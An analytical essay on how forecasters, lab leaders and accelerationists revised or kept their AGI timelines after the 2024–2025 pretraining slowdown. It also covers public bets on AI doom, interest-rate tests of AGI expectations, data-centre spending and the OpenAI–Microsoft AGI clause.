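Oddly, Epoch's index did not speed up nearly as much. Perhaps RL was contributing less by then and pretraining made up the difference, or a lower loss on code matters less than OpenAI believes. METR concluded that the relationship between loss and the index isn't stable.

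The recovery did not necessarily come from larger training runs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10^26 operations, in many cases far less. If a GPT-5 with 100 times GPT-4's compute would have needed 10^27 operations, then GPT-4 used about 10^25 and GPT-4.5 about 10^26. By this rough estimate, most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less training compute than GPT-4.5, whose larger size had brought disappointing gains.

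Kaplan explained, in the post that 机器之心 summarises, that better algorithms had come to dominate progress, so the compute used in a run was now a much worse guide to ability than the loss. He even thought that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run. Kaplan and McCandlish were the two lead authors of the 2020 scaling-law paper, which makes this a striking thing for them to say. (Anthropic also has a use for the argument, because it wants lawmakers to lower the 10^26 threshold at which some American AI laws apply.)

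Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since companies need huge amounts for experiments, synthetic data and RL. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that if a large model writes the training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's own training run also excludes much of the compute used to create it. So Anthropic's models may depend on scale in a way that the size of a single training run doesn't measure.

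OpenAI has disclosed less about compute. It attributes the steep fall in its loss mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to AI automating the work, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*. It didn't give the proportions. Epoch had predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, and nobody outside OpenAI can yet say whether it did. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, welcomed the new graph in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) as support for his view that pretraining had never stalled. But he asked to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of time, which would show how much of the improvement came from scale.

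## How each camp read the slowdown

If two people expect AGI soon for the same reason, evidence against that reason should shift both their forecasts in the same direction. Such evidence included the November 2024 reports that larger pretraining runs had disappointed their developers, and the poor reception of GPT-5 nine months later. Several AI-risk forecasters pushed back their predicted dates. Most lab leaders kept theirs and relied more on methods other than pretraining. The accelerationists in this comparison had given no dates, and two of them, who worked in the White House, used the news against people who worry about AI.

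The slowdown isn't a clean test, because pretraining disappointed people just as reinforcement learning began to work. A forecaster could reasonably rely on reinforcement learning instead and keep the same year for AGI. The reasons people gave are therefore better evidence than the dates alone.

| Speaker | Earlier position | Reaction | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen | Wanted faster progress, gave no date for AGI | Models were hitting a ceiling (Nov 2024) | Scaling laws will continue (Apr 2026), still no date |
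| Sam Altman | Superintelligence possible by 2030 to 2035 | "There is no wall" (Nov 2024) | Almost certain by 2035 (Dec 2025) |
| Dario Amodei | Powerful AI in 2026 at the earliest | Models would keep improving (Nov 2024) | 2026 or 2027 most likely (Jan 2025) |
| Ilya Sutskever | Scale was the way to AGI | Gains from pretraining had levelled off (Nov 2024) | Progress depends more on research |
| Ryan Greenblatt | 25% chance of fully automated AI research by 2029 | 2025 was slower than he had expected | 15% (2025) |
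| David Sacks | No date | "Doomer narratives were wrong" (Aug 2025) | State AI laws could lose America the race (Jan 2026) |
| Sriram Krishnan | No date | Imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong" (2025) | No date |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | Fast progress, but slower than Amodei expected | GPT-5 was on trend (Sep 2025) | Just under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (Nov 2026) |
| Gary Marcus | Deep learning was "hitting a wall" (2022) | Scaling had "lost steam" (Sep 2025) | AGI in 8 to 15 years (Sep 2025) |

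### Andreessen sees a ceiling

Andreessen expressed doubts on a podcast released on November 5, 2024, a few days before The Information reported on Orion. He said that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had been "way ahead of everybody else's" two years earlier, but that six models were now on a par with it and "they're sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities" (Observer, 2024).

That evidence doesn't establish a ceiling. Six companies can catch up with a two-year-old model because following is easier than leading, even while the leader keeps improving. OpenAI had previewed o1 in September, and the best scores on Epoch's index were already rising faster than before.

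Andreessen had a better reason for expecting limits, which was that training data is finite. In *'We're running out of human knowledge' to train AI*, Berger (2024) quotes him as saying that developers train the big models on nearly all the text people have produced, and that "there's just literally only so much of that." Guillaume Verdon had told Andreessen much the same in their Twitter discussion the year before.

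He then used the shortage to argue against fears of mass unemployment. He said AI companies were so short of data that they had created a hiring boom, taking on thousands of programmers, doctors and lawyers to write out answers by hand. The boom is evidence that models still needed experts in 2024. But it is little guide to how long the jobs will last, because the companies were paying those experts to write down what a model would need to do their work.

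The slowdown did not make Andreessen want slower development or less investment. His firm was still investing heavily in AI startups, and an investor can tolerate a limit on model capabilities. Tech Brew's *Top AI models may have hit a wall* (2024) suggested that such a limit might not matter for some businesses, which could do a great deal with the models they already had. Andreessen's case for speed applies to any useful technology, with or without AGI.

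Jensen Huang also sounded sceptical. "As we speak, AI has no possibility of doing what we do", he said at an Nvidia event in October 2024, less than two years before he announced that AGI had arrived. Such public statements from two of the most prominent accelerationists count against critics' claim that accelerationists have believed all along in near-term AGI from scaling.

### Lab leaders keep their dates

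Altman answered the November reports by posting "there is no wall" on X, but gave no figures. The losses that OpenAI published two years later are consistent with both Altman's claim and his employees' disappointment. His post has held up well as a statement about AI in general, but nobody outside the company could have checked it at the time.

Amodei was just as unmoved. *Ai model llm progress hitting scaling wall* (2024) reports that he told a conference later that November, "As a general matter, we'll see better models every some number of months." He didn't explain why Anthropic still hadn't released its next and largest Opus model. According to a reporter's paraphrase, he also said that AGI could arrive as soon as the next year but wouldn't change our lives instantly, though his essay of the previous month had given 2026 as the earliest date. By January he was calling 2026 or 2027 the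 most likely years, so his confidence had grown over two months that brought the worst news yet about pretraining.

At the same conference Amodei mocked Andreessen's view that AI is only math and so nothing to fear, asking, "Isn't your brain just math?" That month Amodei, who was worried about AI, expected it to improve quickly, while Andreessen, an accelerationist, was talking about a ceiling on its progress.

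Anthropic kept its date after GPT-5 too. At the end of August 2025, its co-founder Jack Clark wrote that things were "pretty well on track" for a system like the one Amodei had described, which companies could build by the end of 2026 and run in many copies in 2027. In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) was surprised that Clark hadn't moved the date, because one of Amodei's shorter-term forecasts had just failed. In March 2025, Amodei had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz estimated the true share at about 40%, or 20% to 25% of the code that people used. A commenter replied that Amodei might have meant code at Anthropic rather than everywhere, in which case his fault was being vague.

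A forecaster who keeps the same date after bad news may be ignoring the news, or it may have concerned only part of what the forecast depended on. The second explanation is at least plausible for Anthropic, since Claude Sonnet had been improving without any gain in pretraining loss. Amodei never said publicly how much of his forecast had depended on pretraining, so nobody can tell how much of it he had to replace.

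Sutskever did change his argument. He had been one of the strongest believers in scaling, and in November 2024 he told Reuters that the gains from enlarging pretraining had levelled off. A year later, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said that the field was going back to an age of research. He expected AI that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years, or between about 2030 and 2045. So he gave up the idea that scale is nearly enough and still allowed for a fairly near date. (He also had a new company by then, with far fewer chips than OpenAI and every reason to hope that ideas would matter more.)

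Some people who worry about AI welcomed his change of mind. In a comment on *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that evaluated his claims, one reader hoped that safety groups would plan to make the best of a slowdown if it came. The reader thought a later AGI would give them more time to prepare and no reason to stop.

### Greenblatt revises a number

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published the most careful revision of AGI timelines soon after GPT-5's release. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives his probabilities for AI that can fully automate AI research and development.

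| Full automation of AI research by | At the start of 2025 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2029 | 25% | 15% |
| Start of 2033 | 50% | 45% |

Greenblatt shifted ten percentage points of probability for automated research away from the period before 2029, moving half to 2029–2032 and half to 2033 or later. Greenblatt now thought it much less likely within three years, but only slightly less likely within eight.

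Greenblatt made this change even though progress sped up that year. METR's time horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days over the longer run. But at the start of the year, he had thought companies might get enormous gains from scaling up RL, especially in programming. He had thought that by the time he made this change, models might succeed half the time at tasks that take a person eight hours. They hadn't come close, and some of the speed-up looked like a single jump when o3 came out.

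Readers can dispute each step of his reasoning separately. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days. At that rate, AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in about four years, or around August 2029. He then allowed about two years for AI to fully automate research engineering, and another three to 18 months for the rest of AI research. That puts the end of the process between late 2031 and early 2033, which fits a 45% chance by the start of 2033.

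Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would be able to do month-long tasks by the start of 2028, which would require the length of tasks it can do to double about every 96 days. His largest disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo was over whether this growth would speed up before then. Kokotajlo put the chance of a large speedup at about 35%, and Greenblatt put it at 10% to 15%.

The pretraining news played only a minor part in this. Greenblatt suspected that GPT-5 didn't use a much better pretrained model than its predecessors, and took this as a sign that OpenAI got more for its money from RL. He also worried that RL on a fixed pretrained model would bring diminishing returns. But a year of steady gains made him more confident that progress hadn't flattened soon after GPT-4.

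One reader asked whether Greenblatt was making too much of a single model, GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run rather than as good as possible. Epoch's later analysis supports that explanation. But Greenblatt's case depended more on the whole year's trend than on GPT-5, so the objection weakens it less than it would have weakened most reactions that month.

In 2025, Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland also moved their medians to later dates. None of this made Greenblatt less alarmed. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Greenblatt argued that AGI within ten years was likely enough to justify strong action, and that a median of 15 years instead of six wouldn't change much about what to do. He thought people should change their strategy if the chance of very early automation changed a lot, for example if the chance of it happening within three years rose from 20% to 50%. His own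 estimate of the chance of early automation fell, and by much less than that.

Other people who worried about AI drew conflicting lessons from the same summer. Commenting on Mowshowitz's post, Thane Ruthenis wrote that months of trying the latest models on mathematics and programming had left him more certain than ever that language models wouldn't scale to AGI. He compared them to Cyc, a decades-long project to type common sense into a computer by hand, which had taken $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. The number of facts in Cyc had also grown exponentially, doubling every six years, but Cyc never became intelligent. Even so, he gave about a 20% chance that language models would transform the world or destroy it.

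Comparing METR's curve to Cyc's is a useful warning against trusting a curve just because it is smooth. The comparison is less useful for forecasting, because Cyc's curve measured what people had put into the system, while METR's measures what a model can do.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to the same post, thought that the summer's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad had made it impossible to rule out AGI from language models of roughly the present size. He thought the models clearly lacked the ability to keep learning, and that nobody knew how hard it would be to add. The two commenters had watched the same models but disagreed about the scaling hypothesis itself.

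### What Sacks and Krishnan denied

On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X, "The Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, his main point was that fear of one dominant model now looked far-fetched.

He was referring to the "rapid take-off" narrative, in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and quickly becomes a superintelligence. He pointed out that the leading models scored about the same, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were developing different strengths.

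Sacks wrote less about AGI in his post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces in full. He called AGI "overhyped" in passing, while arguing that people exaggerate the threat to jobs. He thought current models were "still at zero" at setting their own goals and needed people to supply context and check the results. But he praised companies' progress and granted that the situation could change. He denied that a fast takeoff was happening, but he didn't claim that AGI was impossible or estimate when it might come.

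He was right that takeoff had not begun by August 2025. If one company had already had a model that was rapidly improving itself, its competitors could hardly have kept catching up. He was also right that *AI 2027* had misjudged the size of the leading company's lead. But *AI 2027* places takeoff in 2027, so its absence in 2025 doesn't refute the scenario. Close competition also doesn't indicate when AGI will arrive, because five companies could all reach it within months of each other.

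The economist Tyler Cowen agreed with Sacks in a post on Marginal Revolution. He was "quite pleased" with GPT-5 but still thought it counted against the extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive. That position is consistent with wanting AI companies to move fast, and it differs from the belief that critics describe.

Most of Sacks's post was about the economy. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, sorts it into four reasons for optimism: competition, open models, specialised products and the continuing need for people. Sacks estimated that open models, which anyone can download and adapt, offer 80% to 90% of the ability at 10% to 20% of the cost. He most feared an alliance of companies and the state that used AI to censor and control people, and he thought strong competition made this less likely.

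In January 2026 he used his optimism more directly, warning at Davos that a "fit of pessimism" could make America lose the AI race if its states passed 1,200 different AI laws (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). This argument doesn't depend on a slowdown. Someone who expected AGI within a year could make it more forcefully, since losing the race would then matter more.

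Krishnan went further than Sacks. He was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI and a former partner at Andreessen's firm, and he wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". This is a claim about timing, and it directly contradicts the belief that critics attribute to accelerationists. He didn't say what he meant by imminent, and he put off his reasons for a later post. A month after GPT-5's release, Mowshowitz had seen him offer no evidence except GPT-5. (The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* reported in 2026 that he would leave at the end of June, with plans for an outside institution that would go on influencing AI policy.)

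### Mowshowitz's rebuttal

Mowshowitz answered both men on September 9, 2025. He accepted that OpenAI had botched GPT-5's launch but argued that the model's gain over the original GPT-4 was in line with the trend. OpenAI had released only one notable model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but it released several between GPT-4 and GPT-5 and faced strong competition from other companies, so people had already got used to most of the gain.

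He quotes a commentator called Prinz, who pointed out that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to o3 four months earlier, or saved it for the reasoning model that had just won gold at the Olympiad and might be ready four months later. Progress would have been the same in each case, but Krishnan would have been disappointed by something different, or not disappointed at all.

Mowshowitz also asked what "imminent" meant. If Krishnan meant within six months, or perhaps a year, Mowshowitz thought his position was reasonable. He objected when people used the failure of that narrow forecast to justify policies that would make sense only if AGI were decades away. He compared them to someone in 1911 who had heard warnings of a great-power war five years earlier and concluded that the danger had passed because no war had come.

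The analogy is fair up to a point, but people can use it to defend any warning until the deadline, including one that never comes true. Mowshowitz also made firmer claims. He treated AGI in 2026 as practically impossible, offered large odds against 2027, and considered median forecasts from 2028 to 2040 or beyond defensible. That range is wide enough to include the forecasts of Amodei's critics and some of his admirers.

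Mowshowitz pointed to a prediction by Jason Calacanis, who hosts a podcast with Sacks, that Amazon would replace all its factory workers and drivers with robots before 2030. When challenged, Calacanis said it would be reality in 2035. Mowshowitz argued that meeting either date would require AGI, a solution to robotics and enough time to install both everywhere. Sacks and Calacanis seem to agree much less about the next ten years than they do about regulation.

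### Marcus claims vindication

Marcus saw the slowdown as confirming what he had argued since March 2022, when he published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". In a September 2025 New York Times essay, which Mowshowitz criticizes at length, he wrote that GPT-5 had failed simple mathematics questions and shown "decisively" that progress from scaling had slowed. He thought the chances of AGI by 2027 now seemed remote and that governments should rethink policies based on inflated expectations.

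Marcus's critics replied that GPT-5 was a poor test of scaling because OpenAI hadn't scaled it up much. He answered that GPT-5 was surely larger than GPT-4, and that OpenAI had encouraged people to expect a scaled-up model. If the company had decided not to enlarge it, he argued, that was even better evidence that it no longer thought scaling was worth the money.

Marcus's second answer was partly right. Making models bigger was no longer the best use of the next dollar, and OpenAI did find cheaper gains elsewhere. But he was wrong to treat this as a limit on the whole field. A year later, GPT-6 Astra's benchmark scores and the faster fall in pretraining losses showed that progress hadn't slowed.

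Asked on X about a forecast of AGI in 4 to 15 years, Marcus said that with 8 to 15 "we might reach an agreement", which would mean 2033 to 2040 counting from 2025. Four years seemed "awfully unlikely" to him. Greenblatt, who works on AI risk, gave a 45% chance of automated AI research by the start of 2033. The sceptic and the risk advocate took opposite sides over GPT-5, but their timelines were only a few years apart, and both were far from Amodei's. Readers of the Times essay wouldn't have known this, because it gives no timeline.

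No result so far has tested Marcus's range, which doesn't begin until 2033. His remark about 2027 will come due much sooner.

### When progress sped up again

In 2026 new evidence pointed to faster progress, which gave a second test of what changed people's minds. Greenblatt's expected doubling time of 170 days soon looked too long against METR's newer measurements. In April and again in November, the AI Futures forecasters moved their dates earlier in response to strong evidence of acceleration. They had previously moved them later when that evidence was weak, so their forecasts followed the evidence in both directions, as forecasts should.

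Andreessen changed his mind as well. In January a16z was already advertising his views on "fast capability gains", and by April he was "a complete believer" that the scaling laws would continue. In the interview, transcribed in Latent Space's *Marc Andreessen introspects on The Death of the Browser*, he said that well-informed sceptics could still have dismissed language models as pattern completion until the spring of 2025. He said OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 had refuted that view, and that breakthroughs in coding, agents and self-improvement followed. He didn't mention his own claim of a ceiling in November 2024, which he made during the period when he now says doubt was reasonable.

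Andreessen and Kokotajlo offer the episode's best evidence that an accelerationist and the risk forecasters respond to the same facts. Kokotajlo's account of why the dates moved includes reasoning models, coding agents and AI that helps to improve AI. Andreessen also drew a bold conclusion from coding. He called it in many ways the hardest case and argued that if AI can do it, AI will work in everything else. Demis Hassabis had argued nearly the opposite at Davos.

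Andreessen's comparison of scaling with Moore's law explains how he can believe in scaling and still expect occasional walls. He regards both as self-fulfilling predictions rather than real laws, because they give engineers a target and investors a reason to fund the work of reaching it. The curve will sometimes seem to have stalled, he said, and then engineers will "punch through the walls" and it will pick up again.

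This describes fairly well how the industry got from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6 Astra, but it is hard to test as a forecast, because any slowdown can be called a wall that nobody has got through yet. Andreessen himself supplied the best counterexample. He recalled that in 1996 the US Commerce Department reported that internet traffic was doubling every quarter, which would mean growth of about 4,000-fold over three years. That scaling law was widely believed too, and telecom companies borrowed heavily to lay cable for the expected traffic. Traffic kept growing, but even with all that investment it was no longer doubling every quarter by 1998 or 1999. About $2 trillion disappeared in the crash, and the cables took some 15 years to fill.

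He still gave no date for AGI. He criticised "AI purists" who had spent their lives in laboratories, saying they forgot how messily the rest of the world adapts.

The bad news of 2024 had barely changed Amodei's forecast, but the good news of 2026 led him to write that September that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The reason he gave was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Altman and Elon Musk quickly supported him. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) lists other motives a cynic might suspect, including a wish to escape a ruinously expensive race or to form a cartel.

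An accelerationist can accept that reason too and still reject the demand. Prakash Narayanan, an online commentator who once had "e/acc" in his profile but later decided the movement wasn't for him, debated the AI-risk advocate Liron Shapira in late 2026. Shapira says in *There’s ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050* that the two agreed on how fast the technology was advancing. Narayanan expected recursive self-improvement within a year and thought AI might already be smarter than any individual person, but he put the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero". He argued that no single AI can take control of the future because many companies compete and somebody has to pay for every data centre. Sacks had made much the same argument about competition in August 2025, when he was calling AGI overhyped.

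## Whether people act on the dates they give

Anyone can name a year for AGI, and naming a near one often benefits the person who does it. A company head who predicts AGI in two years can raise more money than one who predicts slightly better software, and can tell recruits that by not joining they would miss the most important project in history. A campaigner who predicts AGI that soon may get politicians' attention faster. Some critics conclude that the dates are mostly marketing.

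What people do can test that charge, but much of what believers in near-term AGI do would also make sense for someone who expected AI only to become very useful. An action is good evidence that someone believes in a near date only if a person with the weaker expectation would have acted differently.

### The marketing charge

The technology scholar Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims and so helps spread them. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw comes to the term through the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the "mind-control ray" that Mark Zuckerberg sells to Meta's investors. A critic who warns that Meta can control people's minds repeats that sales pitch. In the same way, an activist who says that OpenAI is two years from a machine that could kill everyone also tells investors that it is two years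 from the most powerful product ever made.

This warning about the effect of such talk is fair, but it doesn't establish why people talk that way. Eliezer Yudkowsky made his forecast for 2020 in 1999, when nobody had an AGI product to advertise. His example covers only the early believers, though, and many people who give near dates today entered the field after investors began funding it. Investors also tend to back founders who believe their own forecasts, so the industry's dates could be too early even if everyone in it were sincere.

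Having a motive to make a claim doesn't make the claim false. A roofer who says a roof leaks stands to gain from the repair, but it still makes sense to check for damp.

### Bets on the end of the world

Someone who bets that everyone will die can't collect after winning, so the economist Bryan Caplan pays up front. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by January 1, 2030 (Caplan 2017). Nobody else took the offer for nine years. Then Greg Colbourn accepted it for $250, as Caplan announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026).

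The believer can expect to profit from a bet only if he thinks the event is more likely than the break-even probability set by the bet's terms. The last column gives that probability, ignoring interest.

| Believer and opponent | If the believer is right | If he is wrong | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Caplan, 2017 | He keeps $100 | He repays $200 | 50% |
| Colbourn and Caplan, 2026 | He keeps $250 | He repays $500 | 50% |
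| Brundage and Marcus, 2024 | Marcus gives $2,000 to charity | He gives $20,000 to charity | 91% |
| Karnofsky and Caplan | He wins $5,000 | He pays $1,000 | 17% |

If Yudkowsky could earn 2% a year above inflation, his $100 would grow to about $129 over the 13 years to 2030, so he would need only a 35% chance of doom to break even. Colbourn's money would have less than four years to grow, so he would still need about 46%.

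These sums are small enough that the publicity may be worth more than the money. Caplan also wrote that Yudkowsky was impressed by his perfect record in public bets, which would not normally be a reason to bet against him. But Colbourn has risked more in another bet. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us* describes a €10,000 bet on whether AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. Colbourn wanted to show how serious he was, and had offered to bet up to $250,000. Someone who expected useful AI but no AGI soon would expect to lose that money. Of all these bets, this one is the clearest evidence of belief, though only of Colbourn's.

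Miles Brundage's odds look even bolder. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage agreed that Brundage wins if AI can do eight of ten tasks by that date. Four of the tasks are at the limit of what the most capable people can do, such as writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay or making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Even if AI can do the other six, it must also do at least two of these four for Brundage to win. Judging by the stakes alone, he should take the bet only if he is more than 91% sure he will win.

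However, both men promised to donate their own stakes whoever wins. If Brundage loses, he gives up only the right to choose which charity gets his $20,000. His reputation is probably the larger stake. Brundage bet on a near date while also thinking there should be "brakes" on AI progress.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, made a much more cautious bet. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins if, in any year up to 2044, the world economy is at least four times its 2024 size or at most half of it. Quadrupling in 20 years takes growth of about 7.2% a year, which the world has never sustained. But to break even he needs only a 17% chance that one outcome or the other happens by 2044, so a person could sensibly take his side while thinking AGI is probably decades away.

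In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk to a bet over his claims about AGI. Two years later, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. In response, Marcus relayed an investor's offer to raise the stakes to $10 million in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk apparently accepted neither offer, but this is weak evidence that he doubted his own dates, because even $10 million means little to him.

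### Why near AGI should raise interest rates

Bets involve a handful of people. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a test that covers everyone who lends or borrows. They argue that if investors widely expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be far higher than they are. They start from a standard formula in economics:

r = ρ + σg

- r is the real interest rate.
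- ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, partly because they might die before it comes.
- σ measures how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time.
- g is the growth rate of the economy.

Suppose σ is 1 and ρ is 1%. With growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone became certain that AI would raise growth to 30%, the real interest rate would be 31%. People who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save, so borrowers have to pay more to attract their money.

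Expecting extinction has the same effect, through ρ. If someone who sees a 50% chance that humanity will be gone next year borrows $10 at no interest, he expects to repay only $5 on average, because he will repay nothing if humanity is gone. He would want to borrow until the interest rate reached 100%.

Both fearing AGI and welcoming it push interest rates up, so the test is unusually suitable for comparing people who hold these views. In Chow and his colleagues' model, changing the chance of misaligned AI from 0% to 100% raises the predicted 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%, while changing the date of AGI has a much larger effect.

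| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 (close to Cotra's 2022 forecast) | 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual 30-year rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and his colleagues concluded that investors were rejecting timelines of under ten years.

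Rates have risen since. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on March 31, Halperin gave the 30-year real rate as 2.75%. He called it the highest in 20 to 25 years, but far below what it would be if investors believed what people in San Francisco believe. By November 23 it had reached 3.19%, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German article on American government bonds, which is 1.6 points above its level at the end of 2022. Even if AI caused the whole rise, the table would imply a chance between 20% and 45% of transformative AI by 2043. Daniel Kokotajlo and Dario Amodei expect it much sooner.

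### Better models, lower rates

Many estimates of the natural rate of interest, roughly the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. AI probably did not cause the whole rise, at least not by changing what investors expect. In "Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?", Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) added up the changes in four daily estimates of the rate during the three-day windows around major AI releases. The estimates fell in those windows by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points.

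*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined 30 model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields on long-term government bonds fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were largest when Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI earlier after the release.

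The fall in interest rates after AI model releases is hard to reconcile with the account given by Chow and his colleagues, in which news that AGI is closer should raise rates. Taken literally, the standard economic model implies that each release made investors expect slightly less growth, or made them think that extinction and limitless abundance were both a little less likely. It is hard to see why a surprisingly good AI model would have either effect.

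Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations and say that their data can't settle which is right. One is that AI makes the government's finances look safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* favours this explanation. Another is that good news about AI makes some buyers of safe bonds expect to be worse off. If AI replaces workers and enriches shareholders, workers who expect to lose their income have a reason to save.

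Caleb Maresca of New York University built the second idea into a model. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces his abstract, which reports that growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to nearly zero. If he is right, low rates don't show that investors doubt AGI. Chow and his colleagues had answered a simpler version of this objection by arguing that asset prices mostly reflect the views of the wealthy, who would be getting richer. The dispute is therefore partly about whose savings determine government bond prices.

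Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" covers different things. If AI's main benefit were a drug that added 30 healthy years to life, people who expected it might save more to pay for the drug and the extra years.

AGI could also arrive without the explosive growth in the model. Halperin's benchmark is growth of about 30% a year, and he admits that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect from interest rates. Marc Andreessen expects the world to adopt AI slowly, and an investor who agreed with him could expect AGI in 2028 and still buy a 30-year bond at today's rate. Low rates are therefore decent evidence that investors as a group don't expect explosive growth within ten years, but much weaker evidence about when they expect AGI.

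### Who borrows as if the world were ending?

The interest-rate argument also implies that someone who disagrees with the market should act on that disagreement, for example by borrowing now at rates he thinks are too low or by betting against government bonds, which lose value when rates rise. Chow and his colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had written publicly about betting against 30-year bonds. Anyone who made that bet at the end of 2022 and held it would probably have made money. A fund of inflation-linked bonds that loses 20% of its value for each one-point rise in rates would have lost roughly 32%, before interest. But the profit wouldn't show that he had been right about AI. The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) attributes the recent rise in rates to inflation, a resilient economy, and heavy borrowing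 by governments and companies, some of it to build AI data centres.

Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy his final years, and thinks people who took their pessimism seriously would do so. This is a good argument against someone who is nearly certain of doom by 2030, but it proves little about anyone less sure. A person who sees a 10% chance of extinction within four years should be willing to pay only about 2.7 percentage points more interest a year than he otherwise would. Interest rates on personal loans often exceed the government's borrowing rate by more than that. He would also still owe the money if he survived, which he considers 90% likely.

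Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* describes two common answers that people who expect doom give when asked why they don't bet on their beliefs. Some say that nobody can bet on such an event. Others say that they did, by buying Nvidia shares, and got rich.

Buying Nvidia shares doesn't show that someone believes in AGI, because the company also does well if AI is merely popular. The same is true of investing in Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund, although he set it up expressly for AGI. If businesses buy enough AI to keep the data centres busy, an AI fund can prosper without AGI arriving in 2027, or ever. A fund manager also invests other people's money, so his choice of career is better evidence of his belief than the fund's size. Chow and his colleagues, who thank Aschenbrenner for his help, even argue that safe transformative AI could lower share prices by raising interest rates, which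 would make future profits worth less today.

### Spending on data centres

AI companies' spending on computing power is much larger than any bet on when AGI will arrive. Halperin mentions a Meta bond of about $27 billion, which he understood to be the largest of its kind in history. He says that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars, and their own careers, because they believe something like another Industrial Revolution is coming soon.

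Much of that spending would make sense without the belief. A company can use the same chips to train a model and to serve customers, and customers already pay a great deal. Halperin thinks the boom could end up like the late 1990s, with fast growth and large revenues for AI companies but no economic explosion over the next five years. An executive who expected that outcome would still build data centres.

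The size of the investment could still distinguish the two beliefs if a company spent more than any ordinary business could repay. Lenders already worry about being repaid. The Straits Times reported that the debt of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had fallen in price, and that investors were concerned about slower revenue growth at Anthropic. A lender who expected AGI within two years would presumably have bigger concerns than repayment.

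### A contract that put a price on AGI

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is unusual because money depended on whether AGI had arrived. The two companies also had reason to negotiate it carefully, whatever they told the public.

Under the original AGI clause, Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI. The companies revised their agreement in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) said that it would keep receiving a share of OpenAI's revenue until an expert panel verified AGI, and that it could now pursue AGI independently. In February 2026, the companies said that their definition of AGI was unchanged. On April 27, 2026, OpenAI announced that the payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) took this to mean that the clause no longer applied.

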